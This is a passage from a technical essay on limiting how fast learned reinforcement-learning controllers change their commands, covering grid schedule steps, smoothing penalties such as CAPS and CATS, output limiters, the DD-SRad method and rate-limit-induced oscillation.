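A controller that learns by trial and error has to try commands with unknown results, usually by adding a random number to each command. If that number has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and is redrawn independently every second, the command moves by about 11 points per second on average, more than five times the 2% limit used earlier. Over an hour, this movement adds up to about 400 full strokes of the valve.

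Random exploration does no damage in a simulator, and engineers can turn it off before they connect the controller to a plant. The danger is greatest when the controller keeps learning on the real equipment. A rate limit would then protect the equipment but also make the controller's experiments less varied, so it would learn more slowly.

Exploration can also train a controller to keep using extreme commands. Seyde and colleagues found that a simulated point moved by extreme commands covered more ground than one moved by moderate commands. When rewards are rare, a learner that uses extreme commands can therefore find them sooner, and training then reinforces those commands. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes how aggressive exploration can push a network into a region where its output stays close to a limit.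 In that region, the controller reacts too strongly to small errors, and further training changes it only slowly.

### Optimisers that choose only the endpoints

Many plants use a steady-state optimiser, which calculates the best settings for current conditions, assuming the plant has already settled at those settings. In *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Stolte and colleagues tested a learned version at Shell on a model of a two-stage reactor system. The learned optimiser chose 52 settings, including temperatures, pressures and flows, to maximise production within the plant's limits. Its best result for fixed conditions was about 9.2 tonnes per day, against 9.35 for a conventional optimiser.

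The model gives the production at each set of settings, but not how the reactors get from one set to another. Changing all 52 settings together therefore carries no greater penalty than changing one. The learner adjusted its settings in small steps, but these were steps in a search for the best answer, not movements of a real reactor. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that following setpoints over time would suit reinforcement learning better.

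An optimiser can reasonably choose endpoints separately, as long as something below it, such as a ramp block, controls the path between them.

### Electricity schedules that change in steps

Electricity markets similarly leave generators to decide how output changes between intervals. Demand changes smoothly, but generators sell a fixed amount of energy for each trading interval. Suppose demand rises steadily by 1,200 MW every hour. A constant output that supplies the right amount of energy for the hour is 600 MW too high at the start and 600 MW too low at the end. Output then jumps by 1,200 MW at the boundary. With 15-minute intervals, the energy accounts still balance, each jump is 300 MW and the largest mismatch is 150 MW, but there are four times as many jumps.

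Too much generation raises the grid's frequency above its nominal 50 Hz, and too little lowers it. These errors follow the clock because the jumps do, and engineers call them deterministic frequency deviations. The *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists hourly schedule changes, the mismatch between blocks and smoothly changing demand, and block-shaped incentives among the main causes. In a consultation, ENTSO-E (2019) also named generators that start or stop together, usually on the hour. It asked companies what would stop them from spreading these changes out, and proposed ramps between schedule periods as one solution.

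At 9.02 p.m. on 10 January 2019, the frequency in continental Europe fell to 49.8 Hz for nine seconds. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the schedule change that evening coincided with a technical error in the frequency control system, and that about 1.5 GW of demand was disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019) explains that deterministic deviations had become larger and more frequent, and that they use up reserves meant for unexpected events.

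On 1 October 2025, the European day-ahead market switched from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks. Böttcher and colleagues compared the next three months with the same months of 2024. The number of hours in which the frequency strayed by more than 0.075 Hz, ENTSO-E's maximum for these deviations, fell from 458 to 288, and the total time beyond that limit fell from 5.7 to 2.3 hours. Swings with a period of 15 minutes grew, as expected from smaller but more frequent jumps. Three months is a short test, and earlier years also varied a great deal. But the frequency had been unusually poor from July to September 2025, so a gradual improvement already under way probably does not explain the change.

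A dip at 10 p.m. remained after the reform. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that wind turbines slow down or stop then to comply with night-time noise rules. A rule that takes effect at a fixed time can therefore cause an abrupt change even without a market.

Grid operators already use rate limits as one way to reduce these deviations. ENTSO-E reports each year on the ramping requirements they have adopted, as EU rules require (ENTSO-E, 2025).

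### Voltage swings in Spain

CNMC's *Resolución de 20 de octubre de 2025* (2025), a decision by the Spanish energy regulator, records that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported on 29 September that there had been fast voltage swings over the previous two weeks. The operator estimated that abrupt, stepwise schedule changes had caused them.

The operator explained that plants connected through power electronics, such as solar farms, can change their output within seconds, almost as a step. It added that quarter-hourly trading had made large changes in output more likely. Companies had begun trading in quarter-hourly blocks during the day in March, but the day-ahead market adopted them only on 1 October, after the first swings, so the day-ahead change cannot have caused those first swings. The operator also blamed some conventional plants for correcting the voltage too slowly.

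The voltage had stayed within its permitted range throughout, but the operator worried that rapid swings could cause plants or customers to disconnect and so destabilise the grid. On 1 October it told renewable, waste and cogeneration plants to follow ramps when their schedules changed. On 7 October it asked the regulator to require preset ramps from all plants qualified for a particular balancing service, including those not providing it at the time, to minimise steps.

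Generating companies objected that nobody had shown that plants in that service caused the swings or that ramps would stop them. CNMC approved a narrower rule for a limited period. Plants not providing the service could still change their output in steps unless the operator required ramps at certain times for security. CNMC did not approve a separate proposal for stricter voltage control, after the companies warned that forcing a faster response could damage their machines.

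The operator later asked for an extension, saying that the measures were still needed and had not raised costs for consumers (official gazette, BOE, 2025). In December it proposed making them part of the standing procedures, and in January 2026 the regulator announced a decision on those procedures, with another review within a year (CNMC, 2026). These documents show that the operator blamed stepwise changes and that the regulator took the risk seriously, but they don't separate the effect of the steps from the slow voltage response or the other changes in the grid.

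The European and Spanish cases involve markets and conventional automation, and the harm reported is disturbed frequency and voltage, not measured wear on machines.

### Can a controller learn to move gently?

Abrupt moves are arguably the fault of the objective rather than of optimisation. If the objective included the $60 and $10 of wear, the optimiser in the first example would choose the gradual move. A controller that planned over many years might also learn to avoid harsh moves because they eventually lead to breakdowns.

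The electricity market offers some support for this. Böttcher and colleagues report that owners of conventional thermal plants often link their offers across several quarter-hours to avoid the cost of short starts. These linked offers help to preserve the hourly steps. The owners account for the cost of starts because they pay it, but they don't account for the effect on the grid's frequency.

Seyde and colleagues also found that simulated robots moved more smoothly when penalised for the size of their commands and for changes between them. The penalties reduced a four-legged robot's performance on its original task. In some tasks where rewards were rare, learners that could choose small commands stopped exploring and earned no reward, because staying still avoided the penalty. Seyde and colleagues did not derive the penalties from measured damage, so they did not test a penalty that accurately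 reflects wear.

A long horizon is hard to achieve because most learners discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the value that He and colleagues used, and one step per minute, a $1 million failure 24 hours away counts as a loss of about 50 cents. Fatigue damage takes years to build up. At the Vado Ligure power station, a typical warm start used 0.03% of the rotor's life, so a controller could make more than 3,000 of them before a crack formed. Until then, harsh and gentle starts would earn the same reward, apart from any energy that the harsh ones saved. The learner would also need to see many rotors crack to learn that harsh starts crack them, and no owner would allow that.

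A simulator could produce those failures only if someone had built the damage into it. Neither the Shell model nor the chiller study includes wear. The Shell model has no transitions, and the chiller study represents each machine by a curve of power against load.

A more practical approach is to calculate the wear from each move, much as the limiter at Połaniec calculates thermal stress, and charge the controller for it immediately. The charge must depend on the speed of the move. If every switch incurs the same fee, the jump in the first example scores $5 more than the ramp however large the fee is, so the controller would learn to switch less often but not more slowly.

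But the charge doesn't have to be very accurate. In that example, an optimiser would choose the ramp even if the model put all wear at a fifth of its true cost. Errors in how much the cost of wear rises with speed matter more. Kumar and colleagues estimated that a faster load change costs a large coal unit 1.5 to 10 times as much as a normal one. If the ramp causes $10 of wear and the jump causes 1.5 times as much, the two options cost the same overall. If the jump causes 10 times as much, the ramp is $85 cheaper overall.

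An optimiser will also favour harmful moves when its model underestimates the damage they cause. If the model includes thermal stress but not pressure surges, for example, the controller is not penalised for the surge caused by closing a valve too fast. Setting a rate limit on that valve requires an estimate of the safe speed, but not of the damage from exceeding it, and the limit still works when the wear model is wrong.

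## Ways to limit the rate of a learned controller

An engineer can keep a learned controller from changing its commands too fast in four main ways. The first is to add a penalty on fast changes to the objective. The second is to use a training method that adjusts the penalty's weight automatically until the average change falls below a threshold. Neither of these caps any single change. The third is to put a limiter after the controller, which caps every change but can make learning much harder. The fourth tries to avoid that problem by building the network so that it can only output a permitted change to the previous command.

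### Charging for each move

Move penalties are older than learned controllers. In the 1970s, engineers at Shell developed an early form of model predictive control, whose objective looked roughly like this:

$$J = \sum_k (y_k - y^*)^2 + w\sum_k (\Delta u_k)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the predicted measurement at step $k$, $y^*$ is its target, and $\Delta u_k$ is the change in the command since the previous step. Engineers call the second term move suppression and raise the weight $w$ until the plant runs smoothly enough. In most such controllers, they can also set a hard cap on each $\Delta u_k$, and the optimiser plans within it.

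A designer can charge for the square of each change, as here, or for its absolute size. The two penalties favour different behaviour, as three movements of a valve show (in percentage points, with $w$ = 1):

| Movement | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 60 points | 60 | 3,600 |
| 30 steps of 2 points | 60 | 120 |
| An hour of 1-point moves back and forth, one per second | 3,600 | 3,600 |

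The absolute penalty measures total travel, so it is the same for a jump and a ramp between the same two values. An optimiser will therefore jump if arriving early brings any benefit. The squared penalty strongly favours the ramp, but it is almost zero for very small moves, and an hour of jitter adds no more to it than one large jump. The absolute penalty suppresses jitter better because even the smallest move must bring a benefit of more than $w$ per point. A designer concerned about both jumps and jitter may need both terms.

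Neither penalty sets a maximum speed. Say that each step away from the target costs $c$ for every point of the remaining gap, and that the controller covers a distance $D$ in $n$ equal steps. With the squared penalty, the total cost is

$$\frac{wD^2}{n} + \frac{cD(n-1)}{2}$$

The cost is lowest at $n = \sqrt{2wD/c}$, which gives a speed of $\sqrt{cD/(2w)}$ per step. An engineer who wants a 60-point move to proceed at 2 points per step would choose $w = 7.5c$. With that weight, a 100-point move proceeds at 2.6 points per step. If being off target becomes four times as expensive, perhaps because of a price spike, the 60-point move speeds up to 4 points per step. The controller moves fastest when the move is large or being off target is expensive, and large moves often do the most damage.

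### Smoothing the network itself

In reinforcement learning, a designer can subtract the same penalty from the reward. The learner then has to find out by trial and error which part of its reward came from moving gently. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that such penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) leaves them out of its comparison because their effect depends heavily on the task and is rarely sufficient.

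Many researchers instead put the charge in the training loss, the quantity that the software minimises when it adjusts the network. The loss tells the software directly how to change the network to make its commands smoother. Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), from 2021, set the pattern with two extra terms:

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda_T\,\|\mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t+1})\| + \lambda_S\,\|\mu(s_t) - \mu(\tilde{s})\|$$

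$L_{RL}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\mu(s)$ is the command that the network chooses in state $s$. The term with weight $\lambda_T$ penalizes the difference between successive commands. The term with weight $\lambda_S$ penalizes the difference between the command for $s$ and the command for a slightly altered state $\tilde{s}$, which the software makes by adding random noise to the readings. This second term makes the controller less sensitive to sensor noise, but also less sensitive to real changes that need a sharp reaction, such as a change in a pressure close to its trip point.

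In January 2026, Kwak and Hwang published a replacement called ASAP. It avoids artificial noise by having a second output of the network predict, from the previous state, which command the network will choose next. Training then pulls the actual command towards the prediction. ASAP also takes over a term from a 2024 method:

$$L_T = \left(\frac{\Delta u_{k+1} - \Delta u_k}{\tanh(\Delta u_{k+1} + \Delta u_k) + \varepsilon}\right)^2$$

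Here $\Delta u_k$ is again the change in a command at step $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The numerator measures how much the command's speed changes. If a valve goes from 20% to 30% to 40% in successive seconds, the numerator is zero, so there is no penalty for a steady ramp at five times the 2% limit used earlier. If the command moves away and comes straight back, the denominator shrinks to $\varepsilon$ and the penalty becomes very large. The term therefore suppresses oscillation without limiting speed. This may suit a robot's leg, which has to move fast but evenly, but it does not protect a thick steel wall, where a steady fast ramp produces the stress.

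Researchers usually measure the result with a smoothness score, which multiplies the strength of each frequency in the command by that frequency and averages the products. A lower score means smoother commands, but the score doesn't measure the largest single move. When Kwak and Hwang used the prediction idea to retrain a controller for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the controller's score fell from 0.857 to 0.712. Its return, the total reward in a trial, rose slightly from 3,330 to 3,478.

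Kobayashi and Yamanaka, in a manuscript submitted in June 2026, repaired an older method called L2C2. This method compares the controller's behaviour in the current state with its behaviour in a random state nearby, where the distance to the next state defines "nearby". It is meant to smooth most strongly between states that are close together. They found three faults, all of which weakened the smoothing where it mattered:

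- The method took the distance between two states from whichever reading differed most. With many readings, at least one nearly always differs by close to the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance is 0.67 with two readings but 0.98 with 50, so the smoothing was almost always at its weakest. The new version adjusts the distance for the number of readings.
- The measure of difference between two behaviours had an upper bound. Once they differed greatly, a further increase barely changed the charge, so training had little reason to bring them closer. The new measure has no such bound.
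- The method averaged the charge over all samples, so a few very abrupt responses hardly counted. The new version uses a tilted loss, which gives the worst cases more weight. If 99 samples have a charge of 0 and one has a charge of 10, the average is 0.1, but a standard tilted loss can give 5.4.

The last fix, the tilted loss, is the most relevant to machinery, because a single bad move can damage a machine. Kobayashi and Yamanaka report that it strengthened smoothing without reducing performance on three benchmark tasks, and made a real four-legged robot's walking smoother and more energy-efficient. However, it only lowers the largest penalties seen in training and does not set a maximum.

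In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues went back to a simpler penalty in a method called CATS. It charges only for the squared difference between successive commands, and the weight rises in a straight line from zero at the start of training to its full value at the end. They compared the methods on five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms, training each combination ten times. With Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, the average smoothness scores were:

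| Task | Plain SAC | CAPS | Original L2C2 | ASAP | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2.286 | 2.264 | 2.276 | 1.383 | 0.557 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1.507 | 1.235 | 1.249 | 0.655 | 0.259 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 1.268 | 1.178 | 1.081 | 0.795 | 0.419 |
| Lunar lander | 0.424 | 0.355 | 0.441 | 0.248 | 0.196 |
| Pendulum | 0.984 | 0.376 | 1.189 | 0.485 | 0.291 |

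Over both algorithms, CATS lowered the score by an average of 63.2%. The reductions ranged from 7% for the lunar lander to 91.3% for the Ant, both with the other algorithm, PPO. CATS also kept or raised the return in nearly every case. Part of its lead over CAPS, L2C2 and ASAP may come from tuning. Ahn and colleagues searched for the smoothest CATS setting that preserved the return, but ran the other three methods with settings collected for the ASAP study.

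CATS has no term for sensor noise, but its penalty indirectly makes the network less sensitive to it. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their commands towards the command for that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between such pairs of commands is at most twice the penalty. Nearby states often lead to the same next states, so a small error in a sensor reading changes the command less.

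Sensor noise weakens the effect. With noise of up to half of each reading's normal spread, the CATS score on the Hopper rose from 0.259 to 1.429, almost the score of plain SAC with perfect sensors. Plain SAC scored 2.501 under the same noise, so CATS was still much smoother. But if a plant's instruments deteriorated, its controller would gradually lose most of the smoothness measured at the start.

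The rising weight helps the learner find good behaviour before the penalty strongly favours smooth commands. On the Ant with SAC, the rising weight gave a return of 4,251, against 3,656 with no penalty and 2,572 with the full weight from the start. The constant weight did produce smoother commands, with a score of 0.290. The rising weight suits training in a simulator, but on real equipment it would leave the machine least protected at the start, when a learner's commands are most erratic.

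Smoothness can also determine whether a controller works outside the simulator. In a test with a robot arm, the unsmoothed PPO controller came within 5 cm of its target in 88.5% of simulated attempts but only 2.8% of real ones. CAPS and CATS were equally smooth in the simulated test, so the advantage of CATS on the benchmark tasks may not carry over to every machine.

### A penalty and a filter on a chemical column

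Si, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing High-Frequency Action Noise in DRL-Based Process Control*, applied similar ideas to industrial equipment, a thermal regeneration column that uses heat to remove absorbed sulphur compounds from methanol so that the plant can reuse the methanol. Plain SAC made the commands fluctuate too much for a process that should run steadily. They tried a reward term that restrains the amplitude of the commands, a low-pass filter and a Kalman filter, which estimates the true value of a noisy signal by weighing each new value against a prediction. The reward term combined with the Kalman filter worked best. Compared with plain SAC, this combination reduced the fluctuation in steam use by 85.5%, in cooling water use by 82.8% and in sulphur concentration by 90.8%.

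The abstract calls these "experimental results" but doesn't specify whether the column was real or simulated, so they can't be taken as evidence from a working plant. The improvement over plain SAC is also hard to judge, because SAC picks its commands at random around a preferred value while it learns. If plain SAC was still doing this during the comparison, switching the randomness off would have removed some of the fluctuation without any drawback. The abstract also gives no comparison with the column's conventional control.

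Both remedies reduce typical movement without capping it. The Kalman filter acts after the network, as a limiter does, but a larger request still produces a larger move, as with the low-pass filter in the earlier valve example.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Choosing the weight of a penalty takes many trials, and the right value changes with the task. A constrained training method lets the engineer state how much movement is acceptable and finds the weight itself. The usual rule is

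$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, $C$ is the measured average movement, $d$ is the permitted average and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight adapts. The weight rises while $C$ is above $d$. When $C drops below $d$, the weight falls, and the controller can use the rest of its permitted movement.

*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* applies this approach to a simulated aircraft whose controller learns in flight. One network turns the error in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, into a target for the pitch rate. A second network moves the control surface to reach that target. The threshold comes from the rate limits of the actuator or the command, so the engineer sets a physical quantity instead of guessing a weight. For example,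 if the surface can turn at 60 degrees per second and the controller runs 100 steps per second, the threshold would be 0.6 degrees per step.

Because the learning happens in flight, the method has to use little computation. It therefore penalizes only differences between successive commands and leaves out the CAPS term for altered states, which needs a batch of extra samples at every step. It also places a low-pass filter between the two networks during learning. According to an earlier study that the paper cites, a filter added after training can cause oscillations that never die out.

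In the simulations, these additions made the aircraft fly more smoothly and follow its target better. However, the analysis assumes noise-free measurements, so it doesn't cover noise, one of the main causes of abrupt moves. The controller also has to learn in flight how the control surface affects the aircraft. Early on, its estimate can have the wrong sign, which pushes the training in the wrong direction. A penalty weight that adapts from experience gives little protection in those first moments.

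Even when such a constraint works as intended, it allows single violations as long as the long-run average stays within the threshold, as Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) point out in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*. With an average limit of 2 points per step, a valve can jump 60 points in one step and then stay still for 29 steps. If the constraint instead limits the average square of each change to 4, the same jump uses up the allowance for 900 steps. At one step per second, that still permits 96 such jumps a day.

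### A limiter behind the controller

A limiter works with any controller, including a language model or a recently retrained network, and an engineer can test the limiter separately. Its effect on learning depends on how the training software handles it.

The software first has to know the previous command. The same temperature reading may occur with the valve at 20% or at 80%. If the controller requests 50% and the limit is 2 points per step, the next command is 22% in the first case and 78% in the second. A learner that sees only the temperature would find that the same request at the same temperature sometimes opens the valve further and sometimes starts to close it.

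Most reinforcement learning relies on the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A rate limit breaks this property unless the state includes the previous command, so the engineer adds the limiter's last output to the network's inputs. The network's last request would not work, because it may be far from the valve's real position. A filter also breaks the property, because its output depends on its own memory. The flight controller can leave that memory out of its inputs because the filter sits between its two networks.

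The value estimate poses a harder problem. SAC and similar algorithms train two kinds of network. The actor outputs commands, and the critic estimates the total future reward after a given command in a given state. Training then shifts the actor's commands in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

If a valve is at 20% and the limit is 2 percentage points per step, requests for 22%, 50% and 80% all produce a command of 22%. A critic that learns from the requests will correctly assign the same value to every request from 22% to 100%, so the actor gets no signal to lower an excessive one. Its requests can then drift far beyond the limit, and the valve moves at the maximum rate at every step. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem and usually reduce it with a penalty on the gap between the request and the permitted command.

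Training the critic on the applied commands can worsen the problem it is meant to fix. When the valve is at 20%, the critic then has data only for commands between 18% and 22%. If training still evaluates the critic at the actor's request of 80%, the critic's output is pure extrapolation.

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested critics trained on applied commands and critics trained on requested commands, ten times each, on simulated robots. In the hardest walking task, the average reward was 856 with applied commands and 3,959 with requested commands. Penalizing excessive requests raised the second figure to 4,102. On a two-jointed arm with loose limits, the choice made little difference. The limits restricted the joints' torque or power rather than its rate of change, but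 a rate limit creates the same mismatch between requested and applied commands.

Training the actor and the critic on the same kind of command therefore matters more than whether those commands are the requested or the applied ones. Kasaura and colleagues recommend treating the limiter as part of the plant, training both networks on requested commands and adding a penalty.

A learner also adds random variation to its commands, and the limiter has to act after that variation is added. The first claim of *Manufacturing process control using constrained reinforcement machine learning* (2024), a US patent, describes adding noise to the command and then applying a constraint. A further claim lists a limit on the amount of change as one such constraint. Another claim describes finding a command within the step limit and then adding random variation. As worded, that claim would let the variation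 push the command past the limit. The patent describes designs and gives no test results.

### Commands built from permitted steps

A network can also output a change to the previous command instead of a new command. If the software squeezes that output into the range from −2 to +2 before adding it, the command can't move by more than 2 in one step. Different outputs still produce slightly different commands, even when the outputs are large, so the critic's estimate isn't flat.

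This design also lets the learner explore a wide range of positions while moving the valve more slowly. In the earlier example, random variation with a spread of 10 points, redrawn every second, moved the valve by about 11 points per second. Random changes with a spread of 1 point move it by only 0.8 points per second on average, yet after 100 seconds they carry it just as far from where it started.

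In May 2026, Liao and colleagues published a refined version called DD-SRad. The network produces an unrestricted number $z$ for each command, and the software computes the next command as

$$u_k = u_{k-1} + R(z)\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+z^2}}$$

$$R(z) = \begin{cases}\min(\delta,\; u_{max} - u_{k-1}) & \text{if } z > 0\\ \min(\delta,\; u_{k-1} - u_{min}) & \text{if } z < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $u_{k-1}$ is the previous command, $\delta$ is the largest permitted change per step, and $u_{min}$ and $u_{max}$ are the position limits. If $z$ is zero, the command does not change.

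The fraction in the formula always lies between −1 and 1, so the command changes by less than $R$, which is never larger than $\delta$ or the room left before the position limit. This holds for every finite $z$, including the output of an untrained network and any random variation added to $z$. With a valve at 20% and $\delta$ = 2 points, $z$ = 1 gives 21.4%, $z$ = 3 gives 21.9% and $z$ = 1,000 gives just under 22%. With the valve at 99%, no output can raise it by more than 1 point. The command can approach its limits but never reach them, so a valve that has to shut tightly needs an extra rule.

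The formula also preserves the learning signal. Its slope, $R/(1+z^2)^{3/2}$, is positive for every $z$ while the valve has room to move, so the gradient always gives a direction for changing the actor's output. For large outputs the slope becomes very small, about 3% of its maximum at $z$ = 3 and 0.1% at $z$ = 10. Training therefore includes a small penalty on $z^2$ to keep the outputs in the useful range.

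Liao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with tight limits that differed between joints. The table gives the average return with SAC over five training runs with different random starts, with the standard deviation:

| Task | Clip after the controller | Clip with a penalty | Permitted steps with a tanh curve | DD-SRad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,517 ± 137 | 1,998 ± 125 | 2,719 ± 174 | 3,112 ± 788 |
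| HalfCheetah | 1,798 ± 246 | 3,796 ± 59 | 4,205 ± 231 | 4,290 ± 682 |
| Hopper | 1,278 ± 165 | 2,319 ± 208 | 2,334 ± 276 | 2,610 ± 183 |
| Humanoid | 5,191 ± 346 | 5,204 ± 176 | 4,868 ± 267 | 5,620 ± 215 |

On the Ant, DD-SRad achieved twice the return of clipping after the controller. The five DD-SRad runs varied widely, but the gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The clipped controller also moved more, using on average 65% of the permitted change per step, against 49% for DD-SRad. On a real machine, this would mean more travel and more wear.

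The tanh column shows results for the same permitted steps with a different squeezing curve. On the Ant, the difference between the two curves is well within what chance could explain, so most of the benefit there seems to come from outputting permitted steps rather than from the choice of curve.

According to the list of settings from Liao and colleagues, both clipping versions trained the critic on requests, and the better one differed by its penalty. This doesn't fit their explanation that plain clipping gave a weak result because its critic didn't take the clipping into account. Kasaura and colleagues also found that a penalty makes a clipped controller easier to train. On the HalfCheetah, the penalty alone closed most of the gap.

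The Humanoid results differ less, possibly because 12 of the robot's 17 joints had looser limits in the setting labeled "tight" than in the one labeled "wide". Limits that are actually tight reduce performance even with a good method. On the Ant, DD-SRad scored 4,199 with wide limits and 3,112 with tight ones, about a quarter less.

The benchmark also shows the drawback of giving every actuator the same limit. An older method confines the joints' combined change to a sphere whose radius is the tightest joint limit. On the Ant, where four joints may move by 0.2 per step and four by 0.5, the sphere contains about one 2,500th of the permitted combinations of moves. Its return was 1,448 ± 996. A plant would have the same problem if it applied one limit to both a slow steam valve and a fast fan.

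A more detailed simulation of a humanoid robot used limits from the manufacturer's specifications. On rough ground, the robot fell in 49% of trials with DD-SRad and in 88% with clipping. Another robot, on flat ground, rarely fell with either method.

All these tests used simulated robots, whose commands change many times per second, and none measured wear. An industrial valve may respond differently to the method. The formula would be easy to adapt, however. It already treats increases and decreases separately, so each could have its own $\delta$. The guarantee also holds if $\delta$ changes from step to step, so a stress calculation like the one at Połaniec could set it, as long as the network receives the current value as an input. DD-SRad can't yet handle a limit that several commands share, such as a cap on the combined increase of two burners.

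### What each design permits in a single step

The guarantees differ most in situations that training did not cover. For example, a valve is at 20% and limited to 2 percentage points per step when a failed thermometer suddenly makes the network favour 80%.

| Design | Next command | What the design limits |
|---|---|---|
| Move penalty | 80% | Nothing directly; it lowers typical movement |
| Self-adjusting penalty weight | 80% | Average movement, if training has succeeded |
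| Limiter after the controller | 22% | Every step |
| Permitted steps only | Just under 22% | Every step |

If the controller with the self-adjusting weight is still learning, its weight will rise after the jump, too late to protect the equipment. Only the last two designs limit the jump itself, and even with them the valve would keep opening at the permitted rate until somebody noticed the faulty reading. They also let through jitter smaller than the limit, so a move penalty is still useful alongside them.

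A limiter after the controller can add delay and cause the controller's internal sums to build up, as the next section explains. A controller that outputs permitted steps avoids some of these problems because it starts each step from the previous command. But it only guarantees the rate limit if the stored value of that command is right. If an operator moves the valve to 60% by hand while the software still has 20% stored, the first automatic command will be at most 22%, and the valve will drop by at least 38 points at once. The limit also applies per step, so an engineer who shortens the control step from one second to a tenth of a second has to divide $\delta$ by ten to keep the same limit per second. A sensor fault can also make the network output a value that isn't a number, for which the formula has no valid result.

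Building the limit into the network is therefore a good way to train a controller, but the plant's own control system should still have a separate limiter, set in units per second. This limiter would protect against the jump after manual operation and the error in the step length. It has to follow the valve's actual command while an operator is in control, because otherwise it too would start from an outdated value.

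## How a rate limit can destabilise a loop or fail to protect it

A limiter placed after the controller caps how fast the command can change, but it also becomes part of the feedback loop. It delays large, fast corrections, which can make a stable loop oscillate. If the controller does not receive the limiter's output, it may keep raising its request long after it should have stopped. The limiter also lets through any harmful command that stays within the limit.

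### Why a limited command arrives late

Suppose a controller swings its request smoothly between 30% and 70% every 21 seconds. The request changes fastest as it passes 50%, at 6% per second. A limit of 2% per second makes the valve command rise in a straight line. When the request peaks at 70%, the command is still well below it and keeps rising until the falling request meets it. The command then falls at the same rate until it meets the rising request. The valve therefore follows a triangle wave between about 40% and 60%, and peaks 3.4 seconds after the request does.

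Klyde and Mitchell calculate the size and delay of the triangle in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*. If the request swings by $A$ on either side of its middle value at $\omega$ radians per second, its peak rate is $D = A\omega$. In a quarter of a cycle, which lasts $\pi/(2\omega)$ seconds, the command moves from its middle value to its peak at the limiting rate $R$, a distance of $\pi R/(2\omega)$. Dividing by $A$ gives the height of the triangle relative to the request, $\pi R/(2D)$.

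The command peaks at the moment when the falling request meets it. If that happens at an angle $\varphi$ after the request's own peak, the request has dropped to $A\cos\varphi$ by then, so $\cos\varphi = \pi R/(2D)$. To use the result in ordinary loop calculations, engineers keep only the main sine wave within the triangle, which has $8/\pi^2$ of the triangle's height. The gain, meaning the ratio of this sine wave to the request, and the lag are then

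$$\text{gain} = \frac{4R}{\pi D}, \qquad \varphi = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\pi R}{2D}\right)$$

When the command's peak rate is three times the limit, the gain is $4/(3\pi) = 0.42$ and the phase lag is $\arccos(\pi/6)$, or about 58 degrees.

| Peak rate of the request | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the limit | 1 | 0° |
| 2 times the limit | 0.64 | 38° |
| 3 times the limit | 0.42 | 58° |
| 5 times the limit | 0.25 | 72° |
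| 10 times the limit | 0.13 | 81° |

The formulas apply when the peak rate is at least 1.86 times the limit. When the peak rate is between 1 and 1.86 times the limit, the command catches up with the request for part of each cycle, and the lag is smaller.

The lag depends on the size of the swing. A request that moves only 5 points either side of 50% every 21 seconds never changes faster than 1.5% per second, so the limiter passes it without delay. An engineer who tests the loop with small disturbances will therefore not find the problem.

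### From lag to oscillation

A feedback loop is stable because its corrections oppose the error. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error instead, and if it is strong enough, the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can tolerate before this happens, if its gain stays the same.

A proportional-integral controller holds the level of a tank by moving the inlet valve. Without a limiter, this loop has a natural frequency of a third of a radian per second, a damping ratio of 0.9 and a phase margin of 73 degrees, so disturbances die out quickly. With a limit of 2% per second, the loop can sustain the oscillation in the first example, in which the request swings between about 30% and 70% every 21 seconds. It can do so even though the limiter's lag of 58 degrees is 15 degrees less than the phase margin.

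The limiter also weakens the correction to 42% of its size. A weaker loop oscillates more slowly, and at lower frequencies the controller's accumulated error adds more lag, which leaves a margin of only 58 degrees. Smaller swings still die out, but larger ones grow until the valve reaches its end stops. The loop can therefore run well for months and then start to oscillate after one large disturbance.

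Some loops don't have this problem, such as one with a purely proportional controller on the same tank. The tank adds 90 degrees of lag and the limiter always adds less than 90, so the total never reaches 180 degrees.

The best evidence comes from studies of pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's own corrections keep an aircraft swinging. On its first flight in 1959, the X-15 rocket plane began to pitch up and down at about 3.3 radians per second as it came in to land. Its control surfaces could turn at no more than 15 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell report that under the standard criteria, which ignore rate limits, the aircraft does not count as prone to such oscillations. The same analysis puts its instability at a higher frequency, 5.3 radians per second.

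In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested the effect of rate limits in a project called HAVE LIMITS. Three pilots flew an aircraft with adjustable handling while the elevator's rate limit varied between 157 and 10 degrees per second. In one configuration, the simulated airframe was stable by itself. No pilot reported an oscillation even at 10 degrees per second, and a limit of 30 slightly improved the ratings by softening an abrupt response. A second configuration simulated a very unstable airframe, which feedback stabilised so that it behaved like the first when there was no rate limit. In this configuration, every reduction of the limit led to at least one growing oscillation.

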